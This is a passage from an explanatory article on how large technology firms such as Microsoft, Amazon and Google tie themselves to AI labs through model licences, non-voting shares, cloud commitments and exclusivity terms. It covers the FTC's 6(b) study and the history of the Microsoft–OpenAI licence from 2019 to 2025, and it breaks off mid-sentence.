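# Model licences, board observers and similar ties between large technology firms and AI labs

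## How large technology firms and AI labs came to depend on each other

An AI lab is a company whose main business is developing large AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French firm Mistral are examples. The biggest labs rely on far larger technology firms, above all Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, for money, computing power and customers. These partners usually hold narrower rights than an owner would: licences to use a lab's models, shares that often carry no vote, the lab's promise to spend a set sum on the partner's computers, and in some cases a non-voting board observer or a right to advance notice of important decisions. Regulators and scholars disagree about how much power these rights give a partner over a lab.

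In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five technology firms and AI labs to provide details of their deals. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the FTC staff report published a year later, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Press reports and company statements then put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. The sums have since grown considerably. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at about $18 billion and Google's at about $33 billion by 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

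### What a lab needs

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and serving it to users takes more chips for as long as people use it. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). A year later these costs were 55% of revenue, but half-yearly revenue had reached $16.3 billion.

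Data centres take a long time to build, so a lab has to order much of this capacity before it knows how much it will need. Demand for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork products exceeded the company's expectations in 2026, and it scrambled to sign up more suppliers, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

Capital matters even to a lab with plenty of cash because labs order computing power in advance. Using Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the lab had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. He put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. On those figures, Anthropic needs investors less to cover past losses than to convince suppliers that it can pay very large future bills.

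Other counts are lower. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts signed contracts at $671.5 billion for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI, while Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. Some of the commitments behind these totals are minimum payments and others depend on equipment not yet delivered, so a single figure for what a lab "owes" means little. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI could cost it up to $120.5 billion, but Zinner notes that from early 2027 either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

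Labs also depend on the large technology firms to reach customers. Large companies already rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and can add a lab's model to their existing accounts. The cloud firm keeps a fee on each sale. Lichtenberg reported that sales through the three firms' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document that a company must give to buyers of its shares.

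### What the partner firm wants

Cloud companies rent out computing by the hour, and customers increasingly choose a provider based on which models they can run there. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes the AI services on its Azure cloud as a competitive advantage. On an earnings call the same year, Microsoft told investors that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and that the number using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in a quarter.

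Labs are also very large customers. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, from the Polish trade site CentrumXP. That sum combines Azure services with a share of OpenAI's revenue. In the following quarter the figure was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

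When a partner firm invests in a lab, the lab spends much of the money on the partner's cloud services, so the partner gets both shares and revenue. The FTC staff called this circular spending and saw it as a way for partner firms to reduce their potential losses. The partner doesn't keep all of that revenue, however, because it still has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity that the lab uses.

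Partner firms also invest in AI labs to protect themselves against backing the wrong model. Google sells its own Gemini models and Amazon its Nova models, often to the same companies that Anthropic is trying to win as customers. If those companies choose Claude, Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic help offset the lost business. Amazon's private investments, chiefly Anthropic, have already added $62.9 billion in gains to its accounts over the three quarters to September 2026. Google's parent Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake, according to Lichtenberg. Microsoft and Amazon have also hedged by dealing with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

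As a result, the same technology firm can be an AI lab's supplier, owner and rival. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 13,000 public documents on links between AI organisations and observed that firms frequently hold several roles at once.

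### The ties, and what a purchase would give instead

A firm that buys a lab outright gets the voting rights, including the power to choose the directors. It owns the models and decides what the lab builds, whom the lab sells to and at what price. It also takes on the lab's losses and debts. Each of the ties below gives a partner firm some of these rights or obligations.

A *model licence* is a contract that lets a partner firm use a lab's models or other intellectual property without owning them. The firm may do only what the contract allows, whereas an owner may change a model, sell it or withdraw it from everyone else. The lab can also grant the same right to the firm's competitors unless it has promised exclusivity.

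A *director* is a member of the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and votes on the company's largest decisions. A *board observer* has a contractual right to attend the board's meetings and receive its papers, but no vote. An observer can try to persuade the directors but, unlike a buyer of the company, cannot replace them.

Shareholders normally elect the directors, so it matters whether a share carries a vote. A *voting share* gives its holder a claim on the company's value and a say in these elections, while a *non-voting share* gives only the claim. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both kinds. Class A shares have one vote each, and Class N shares, which mainly business partners hold, have none except where the law requires it. The two classes are otherwise nearly identical, and a Class N share generally becomes a Class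 A share, and so gains a vote, when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

Voting rights would give a partner firm little power over Anthropic. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of the board. A partner with 15% of the ordinary votes could not outvote either the co-founders' company or the trust.

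A *cloud commitment* is a lab's promise to spend a set sum on a partner firm's computing services. Unlike in a purchase by the partner, the money goes from the lab to the partner. Zinner explains that if Anthropic spends less with Google or Amazon than it agreed to, it must make up the difference, subject to some exceptions, and that it can end either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to put things right. Such a contract gives the supplier a claim on the lab's money but no authority over what the lab does with the computers.

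### The main ties in December 2026

Anthropic's listing has made its side of these relationships unusually visible. OpenAI has no public filing, so most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from its partners' accounts. Anthropic's filings still have large gaps. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out chip prices and the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends in the contracts attached to its first filing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the prospectus with the partners' own 2026 filings and counted eighteen ties, only four of which are named in both sets of documents.

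In the table, Amazon's and Google's stakes come from Lichtenberg, and the minimum payment to Microsoft comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Nvidia's purchase was part of a $26 billion private sale of Class N shares to seven suppliers, which Anthropic completed alongside its listing (Anthropic, 2026). Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026), which leaves about $6 billion for Microsoft and four chip companies together. The end date of Microsoft's licence comes from VectorShift's summary of Microsoft's results and reflects the terms of October 2025. Amazon's figure for OpenAI is AIStockWire's total of $248 billion for Amazon's contracts with the two labs, minus Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion.

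| Partner firm and lab | Licence or distribution right | Equity | Votes | Cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Licence to models and products through 2032 | About 27% | Unconfirmed | $250bn |
| Amazon and OpenAI | OpenAI free to offer its models through Amazon's cloud since April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | About $138bn |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Resells Claude for a fee | 14.6%; 23.6% if all its loan notes became shares | None | At least $110.0bn, to April 2036 |
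| Google and Anthropic | Resells Claude for a fee | 13.4% | None | At least $121.3bn, to July 2033 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Resells Claude for a fee | Shareholder; size of stake not public | None on the shares it bought in November 2026 | At least $44.9bn, to May 2033 |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Unconfirmed | $10bn of shares bought in November 2026, a little under 1% | None on those shares | Unconfirmed |

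It is unconfirmed whether any of these partner firms holds a board or observer seat in December 2026. The current terms between Nvidia and OpenAI and between Microsoft and Mistral are also unconfirmed.

### Four sources of influence

The table lists almost no votes for these partner firms, yet few people would call them passive investors. Their influence must come from one or more of four other sources: information, consent, fallback and dependence.

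The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud firms technical and business information that other companies may not have, including development methods, confidential chip plans, the lab's finances and its customers' usage. A cloud firm that resells a lab's models also sees how the lab prices them, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus. All of this is useful to a company with competing models. The staff wrote only that partner firms "may be able to use" the information in that way, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

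*Consent* covers what the lab cannot do without the partner firm's agreement. Exclusivity is the clearest example. According to VectorShift, the October 2025 terms gave Microsoft exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies build the lab's models into their own products. CentrumXP reports that a contract change in April 2026 made it possible to offer the models on Amazon's cloud. Until then, Microsoft had a say in who else could sell API access. A consultation right is weaker because the lab only has to tell the partner firm of a decision or ask its opinion, and can still go ahead.

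A partner firm's *fallback* is what it keeps if the relationship ends. A licence with years left to run is a strong fallback, because the firm can go on selling products built on the lab's models after the two have fallen out. Shares are another, since they hold their value even if the companies fall out. Amazon has a third in its older loans to Anthropic. Zinner reports that when the loans mature, Amazon may recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, so it need not wait for the lab to find the cash. A firm with a good fallback can withstand a quarrel, and both sides know this when they negotiate.

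A lab's *dependence* on a technology firm is what the lab would lose if the relationship ended. Cen and colleagues treat dependence as the source of power in the industry, because whoever supplies a scarce input can set the terms on which others get it. The loss is greater when the firm is hard to leave. The FTC staff pointed to two obstacles, contracts that penalise or forbid a move and the technical work of fitting a model to another firm's chips and software. Having alternatives reduces the loss. Anthropic, for example, buys computing from three large cloud providers and sells through all three, so none of them can cut it off completely, although losing any one would hurt.

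Partner firms depend on labs too. According to CentrumXP, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June 2026. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI for $250 billion of its future cloud sales. A minimum payment gives the supplier a legal right to the money, but the supplier can collect only what the lab is able to pay. A supplier that pushed a lab of this size into serious trouble would damage one of its own largest sources of income.

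## What a licence to a model gives the firm that holds it

A model licence can remain in force after a dispute between the firm and the lab, but its value to the firm as a fallback depends on its terms. A licence may provide anything from little more than a customer account to nearly everything the firm needs to build the next model.

### What the partner firm receives

The most limited licence gives access through an API. The lab keeps the model on computers it controls, and the partner firm sends requests and gets answers back. Because the firm never has a copy, it has almost nothing to fall back on if the lab cuts off access, and its products that use the model stop working, at least until it finds another one.

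A firm gets much more if it receives the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, along with the code for running them. It can then serve the model from its own data centres without the lab's help. Apple seems to have such a licence from Google. Both are large technology firms, so this isn't a tie to an AI lab, but it shows how much access a licence can give. According to The Information's *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google's Big Gemini Model*, Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own facilities. Running the model there also affects who sees users' requests. AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data* quotes a joint statement from January 2026 that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and servers.

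A firm with a model's weights can run the finished model, but to make the next one it also needs the lab's training methods. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI treats the two separately. Microsoft's rights to "research", which Microsoft (2025) describes as the confidential methods used to develop models, end earlier than its rights to weights, architecture and code.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that his company could carry on OpenAI's work if the lab disappeared. In the remark, which the FTC staff quote, he mentioned Microsoft's rights to the technology and its people, computing power and data. A deep licence is a good fallback only for a firm that has all of these, because the right to continue a lab's research is of little use without engineers who understand it and enough chips to train a successor.

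### What the firm may do with the model

A *field-of-use* term limits the products or purposes for which a firm may use what it has licensed. Microsoft's 2025 terms, for instance, exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware. A stricter term might let a firm study a model but not sell anything built on it. That firm would gain information, but it couldn't use the licence to keep supplying its customers if the relationship ended.

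The right to modify a model can be more valuable than the right to run it. One method is *distillation*, which uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* explains that Gemini produces answers and the reasoning behind them, and that Apple can use both to train models that need far less computing power. Chinese AI companies are accused of doing this without permission. Apple has already used its right to modify Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists four models derived from Gemini, one for Apple's devices and three for its servers. Apple would still have these models if its deal with Google ended, unless the contract requires it to delete them.

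A lab can protect itself by forbidding the partner firm from building rival models. Microsoft's earlier contract stopped it from using OpenAI's research to independently develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* points out that this left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's pace. Microsoft could sell products based on OpenAI's models, but the ban made it harder to replace OpenAI as the models' developer.

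### Whom else the lab may deal with

An exclusive licence means the lab needs the partner firm's consent to license the model to anyone else. It also makes the lab more dependent on the partner, since the lab has fewer other customers to turn to if the two fall out.

An exclusive licence can still leave the lab with rights to its own models. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI was exclusive, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), but OpenAI kept identical rights for itself and withheld some technology altogether. OpenAI could therefore sell its own models, subject to some restrictions, while other firms could not get the rights that Microsoft had. According to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, the CMA treated the licence as relevant to Microsoft's influence, but also considered the steps OpenAI had taken to pursue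 business of its own.

Exclusivity can also apply to a single product. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business became the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive two months later, as Microsoft (2026) announced.

A *parity clause* lets the lab sell its models elsewhere, but requires it to offer them on the partner's cloud just as early and on equally good terms. Under this clause, the lab needs the partner's permission only to favour its own service or another cloud.

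A *revenue share* entitles one side to a percentage of the other's sales. If it covers the lab's direct sales, the partner firm earns money even from customers who don't use its cloud, and it may learn how much they spend. Payments that continue after a split make splitting more attractive to the partner and less attractive to the lab. A cap limits this effect. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, for example, run through 2030 but can't exceed a fixed total. Payments can go both ways, as they did between these two companies until April 2026.

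### How long the rights last

Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI had a term of about eight years, according to the CMA, and Microsoft's current licence runs through 2032. A leading model can fall behind within months, so a licence that long would lose much of its value well before it expired if it covered only existing models. If it also covers future models, the partner can fall back on newer ones as the lab develops them.

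If the two companies fall out, the contract's terms for ending the relationship early matter more than the licence's end date. The contract may require the firm to stop using the models at once, or let it keep those it already has. The terms most generous to the firm would oblige the lab to keep delivering new models until the original end date, even if the companies no longer worked together on anything else. Microsoft did not explain in either announcement about its revised agreements what would happen to the licence if one side broke the contract.

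### What the FTC study found

Much of what outsiders know about how these contracts work in practice comes from the FTC's *6(b) study*, named after the section of the FTC Act that lets the agency compel companies to provide information for research without accusing them of anything. The commissioners voted 3–0 to send the January 2024 orders, which gave Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to respond, according to the FTC announcement.

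The orders required each company to provide the agreements and its reasons for entering into them. The companies also had to explain how far the partners influenced each other's decisions on products, prices and hiring, and to hand over senior managers' documents on exclusivity and privileged access since January 2022. The staff could therefore compare the signed agreements with what executives wrote about them in private.

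The companies supplied information through September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff combined or anonymised much of it and blacked out many passages. Findings often refer to "at least one partnership" without saying whether it is Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's. The FTC announced that the commissioners voted 5–0 to let the staff publish, but the study made no legal finding and gathered no evidence from competitors or customers. It is good evidence that certain terms and practices existed, but it can't establish how common they are across the industry or whether they are still in contracts in 2026.

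The FTC staff found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud firm access to the lab's core technology, in some cases to test it or use it commercially. The documents described direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, the cloud firm's list of possible collaborations included "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning knowledge about the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text or other data.

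Cloud firms had different plans for this access. At least one saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models were competitive. At another, executives agreed that it made little sense to spend money on both the lab and similar models of their own. A licence can therefore help a firm become a rival to the lab, but it can also lead a firm to stop trying, which makes it more dependent on the lab.

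At least one cloud firm could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which it expected would speed up development. The staff did not report whether the firm went ahead. At least one lab also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products.

At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to work inside the other's teams, where they might spend most of their time. One company called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Nadella later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that Microsoft had obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and in future one for every ten OpenAI employees, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Embedded engineers would still know what they had learned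 after a licence ended, even if their company returned all the documents.

The exchange of staff was also a way for labs to get engineering help from their cloud partners, which could make problems such as server failures easier to avoid. Large models are difficult to run, and engineers would find it hard to fix them without learning something about how they work.

Cloud firms received business information too. The staff found that at least one viewed weekly revenue trends and could see how many customers used the lab's own API. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. One company involved in the study described the labs' financial information as "very sensitive". Some of this information has a reasonable use, since a cloud firm has to decide years in advance where to build data centres and what to put in them. One firm valued its partnership as a "multi-year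 crystal ball" for this purpose.

At least one partnership effectively required the lab to release new models on the partner's cloud as soon as it released them on its own API, and not to reserve substantially better models for customers there. Without this requirement, the lab could have used early releases or better models to draw customers to its own service, where it doesn't have to pay a cloud firm's sales fee.

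According to its internal notes, one cloud firm's "core ask" was to receive a lab's models and updates at the same time as they became available elsewhere. It also sought parity in features, customer support, prices and marketing, and in the pay of the lab's salespeople, so that they would have no reason to steer customers away from its cloud. The notes don't establish that the firm got everything it asked for.

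### How a licence changes a negotiation

Nadella testified that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). Even if that is true, such rights can give a firm considerable influence because they change what it stands to lose if negotiations fail.

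An invented example makes this easier to see. A partner firm and a lab can create a joint value of 100 by working together. If they don't agree, each gets only its fallback. Suppose that they settle on a deal in which each receives its fallback plus half of whatever remains, a standard assumption in the economics of bargaining. If V is the joint value, F the firm's fallback and L the lab's, then:

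Firm's share = F + (V − F − L) / 2 = (V + F − L) / 2

The lab gets the rest. The figures below are made up and don't describe any real partnership.

| Invented case | Firm's fallback | Lab's fallback | Surplus to divide | Firm's share | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surviving licence | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Firm's licence survives a break | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| The licence survives, but is non-exclusive | 60 | 35 | 5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

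Without a licence, the lab has the better fallback and gets the larger share. A licence that survives a break raises the firm's fallback from 10 to 60 and its share from 45 to 70. The firm gains no votes, but its share rises even if it never uses the licence on its own, because both sides know it could. If the lab can then license its models to other companies, its own fallback rises to 35 and it recovers 7.5 points.

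The firm might ask for its larger share as earlier access to new models, a longer period of exclusivity or more work from the lab on the products it cares about, rather than as cash. In this way, a licence can affect a lab's decisions even if its terms don't cover them.

Better fallbacks also make a partnership easier to leave. In the first case, cooperation is worth 70 more than separation. In the last, it is worth only 5 more and either side would lose 2.5 by leaving, so a small disagreement could be enough to end the partnership.

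The example's biggest simplification is that the joint value stays at 100. In practice, the licence may be the reason the firm invests at all. According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. If a surviving licence attracted enough investment to raise the joint value to 150, the lab would get 55 in the second case, the same as without the licence, and above 150 it would get more. But a lab that expects its partner to take most of the gains has less reason to invest in new research, which would lower the joint value.

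The two fallbacks also affect each other. A firm that keeps selling the lab's models after a split competes with the lab for customers. If this reduced the lab's fallback from 20 to 10 in the second case, the firm's share would rise from 70 to 75. The firm's share could later fall as the licensed models became outdated.

Real negotiators may not split the surplus equally or know each other's position. A cloud firm that receives a lab's revenue figures may be able to tell when the lab will run short of cash, and wait until then to negotiate. The example also leaves out rival investors, regulators and employees who might resign. It assumes that a lab wants only the largest possible share, although a lab may turn down a profitable deal that conflicts with its stated mission. The calculation is useful for working out which side a term favours, but nobody outside these companies can reliably estimate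 the value of their fallbacks.

### Ordinary resale through a cloud catalogue

Most companies that sell access to a lab's models have a much narrower agreement. Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure catalogue offer models from many developers. Microsoft reported nearly 1,700 models in May 2024, according to FTC staff. A basic resale agreement lets the cloud firm offer a model to its customers. It need not include training methods, rights to future research or permission to build a rival, and it leaves the cloud firm with little it can use once the agreement ends.

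In its 2024 deal with Microsoft, Mistral promised to offer its flagship commercial models on Azure for a set period and to use some of Microsoft's computing power. Microsoft invested €15 million in bonds that could become a stake of less than 1%. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) noted that Mistral could sell elsewhere and was already doing so through Amazon, the data company Snowflake and its own platform. The distribution terms did not require Microsoft's consent to Mistral's business decisions. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had not acquired *material influence*, the lowest level of control in UK merger law. The law firm Weil notes that non-exclusive supply and distribution were also central when the CMA reached the same conclusion about Google and Anthropic.

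A resale contract can still give a cloud firm power over a lab that depends on it. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a commercial agreement can amount to material influence even without shares, for instance if it makes one company economically dependent on the other. The warning signs the CMA mentioned in its Mistral decision were exclusivity that locks the lab in and restrictions on how the lab sells its own technology.

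Resale also gives cloud firms information. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud firm had data on how often customers chose its own models over other developers' models, and used that data in business decisions. A cloud firm can collect such data on every lab that sells through its catalogue, including labs it has never invested in. A small lab may have little choice but to accept this, because the cloud firm has hundreds of other models to sell and the lab may have few other ways to reach large companies.

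Cloud firms could gain more power over labs as more sales go through their model catalogues. In 2024 the CMA thought these catalogues were still fairly new but might become a way for cloud firms to control how models reach customers. A lab that earned a large part of its revenue through a single cloud would find it much harder to refuse that firm's requests, even under an ordinary resale agreement.

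## The Microsoft–OpenAI licence, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's licence from OpenAI covers far more than the right to resell models, and the two companies have rewritten it several times since 2019. They have never published the contract, but their announcements set out its main terms and Microsoft's accounts give some of the sums. What is known about the arguments behind those terms comes mostly from journalists citing unnamed people and is less certain.

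### From one investment to an exclusive licence

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI made Microsoft's Azure its exclusive cloud provider and named Microsoft its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI gained more at first, because it got money and a supercomputer in return for rights to products that didn't exist yet. Microsoft's advantage grew later, as OpenAI needed more computing and couldn't buy it from another provider.

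In September 2020, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier. Other companies could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but only Microsoft had access to the model itself and could build it into its products. The licence favoured Microsoft, which no longer depended on OpenAI's servers to use OpenAI's best-known model.

The third agreement came in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT. Microsoft said only that it would invest billions of dollars over several years, while press reports put the figure at $10 billion. Azure was to run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. The exclusive licence now covered much more than GPT-3, and Microsoft used it to put OpenAI's models into its search engine, Office programs and coding tools. Both companies gained a great deal, but OpenAI now had only one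 supplier of computing, and Microsoft was building its AI products around another company's research.

The two companies also shared revenue with each other. Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's sales, including ChatGPT subscriptions, according to CNBC reporting cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Neither company gave the percentage in its announcements.

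### How the AGI clause worked

The *AGI clause* was a set of terms that made Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI later said on its website that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been achieved.

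The exclusion suited OpenAI's structure, because the nonprofit that controlled the company had a mission to ensure that AGI benefited all of humanity. An exclusive licence to AGI would have been hard to reconcile with that mission. The clause let OpenAI sell exclusive rights to its current technology while keeping AGI out of the deal.

Press accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. TechYes' *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026) describes Microsoft as losing its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's own wording described a licence to pre-AGI technology, which would still have covered the older models, though these would soon have been outdated.

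The charter's definition of AGI was also hard to apply, because "most economically valuable work" is open to argument. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was making large losses, so this test would have put AGI years away and protected Microsoft's rights for longer. A model could also meet the charter's definition without meeting the profit test, or the reverse.

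Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract contained both tests. It said the board could declare on its own that OpenAI had met the charter's definition, but Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had met the profit test, which the companies called "sufficient AGI". Neither company has published this language. If Wired's account is right, the profit test did not remove the board's power to declare AGI under the charter.

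Fortune (2025) described that power as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration based on a high-performing model. The board didn't have to use the power for it to matter. In the earlier invented example, where cooperation was worth 100 in total, the partner firm's surviving licence gave it a fallback of 60 and a share of 70. Suppose that the firm now sees a one-in-five chance that the lab will cancel the licence, which would reduce its fallback to 10. Its expected fallback drops to 50, and its share to 65:

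Expected fallback = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50

Firm's share = (100 + 50 − 20) / 2 = 65

If the firm were certain that the lab would cancel the licence as soon as talks failed, its share would fall to 45, the same as if it had no surviving licence. OpenAI's real leverage was probably smaller than in this extreme case. Microsoft could have challenged a doubtful declaration in court, and OpenAI would have had to fight that case while running on Microsoft's computers. But the board had dismissed OpenAI's chief executive with almost no warning in November 2023, so Microsoft had reason to take it seriously.

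### More freedom to buy computing, January 2025

By the start of 2025, OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was supplying. On 21 January it announced Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others. The same day, Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusive right to provide new capacity had become a *right of first refusal*. OpenAI could now buy new capacity from another supplier, but only after giving Microsoft the chance to provide it.

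OpenAI gained most from the change. It could look for computing capacity elsewhere, and that summer it agreed to use Google's cloud, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Microsoft also benefited. It no longer had to choose between building everything OpenAI wanted and holding back its largest customer, and it received a large new Azure commitment from OpenAI, though it did not announce the size.

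The licence changed little. Microsoft listed its access to OpenAI's intellectual property, the revenue share and its exclusivity over the API as continuing through 2030. It could use the models and related infrastructure technology in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft also said that it "has approved" OpenAI's plan to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI still needed Microsoft's consent for a decision about its own data centres, although Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board.

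### Windsurf and the restructuring

Two disputes in 2025 showed how a licence could restrict decisions that had little to do with selling models. The first concerned Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool. Bloomberg reported in May that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, one of Windsurf's main competitors, and its licence reportedly covered technology that OpenAI acquired, so the purchase would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology.

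According to press reports, Windsurf did not want Microsoft to get its technology through the licence, and OpenAI could not get Microsoft to agree to an exception. OpenAI's exclusive period to complete the purchase ran out in July, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology instead. The failure of the purchase is documented, but the explanation comes from unnamed sources, and other disagreements may have contributed. If that explanation is correct, Microsoft's broad licence made OpenAI a worse buyer for any company that competed with Microsoft, without Microsoft needing a veto over acquisitions.

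The second dispute was about OpenAI's corporate form. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm, which limited investors' returns, into a *public benefit corporation*, a company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft had a claim on the existing arm's profits, so the two companies had to agree on how many shares Microsoft would get in exchange. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because part of a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on finishing the change by the end of 2025.

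The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was asking for a larger stake than OpenAI would accept. It also reported that OpenAI executives had discussed publicly accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and seeking a federal review of the contract. Neither company confirmed those discussions. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* records that the companies then reached a non-binding memorandum in September and a binding agreement in October.

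In the October announcement, Microsoft supported the restructuring and received a stake worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the new company, counting all convertible holdings as shares. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the figure would have been 32.5%. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement by a certain date, so Microsoft could also reopen other parts of the contract, including the AGI clause.

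### The October 2025 agreement

The most important change for Microsoft was that its licence to models and products would continue through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. The licence now included models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. OpenAI could no longer cut Microsoft off from its newest models by declaring AGI, which had been its strongest threat under the old clause.

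OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Fortune called this a win for Microsoft. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how long they would have to decide or what definition they would apply. As described, the panel could reject a premature declaration by OpenAI but could not start the process itself.

OpenAI still had reasons to seek verification, which would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, the API's exclusivity on Azure, the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. These rights were valuable, but losing them would not have stopped Microsoft from selling products based on OpenAI's models.

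Under the agreement, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods behind its models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. It excluded model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre technology, all of which Microsoft could use for longer.

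It isn't obvious how the two categories fit together. A model that OpenAI trains but never releases counts as research, but model weights do not. Lockwood, in online notes on the agreement, also found the distinction unclear from the announcement. If OpenAI kept its strongest model for its own researchers, the model's classification would determine whether Microsoft could still obtain it after 2030. The full contract may settle this.

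Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other companies, so OpenAI lost its contractual protection against Microsoft becoming a direct rival. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this work before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power. Those limits were well above the computing power used to train the leading models of the time, so they were unlikely to restrict Microsoft at first.

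In return, OpenAI could do more without Microsoft:

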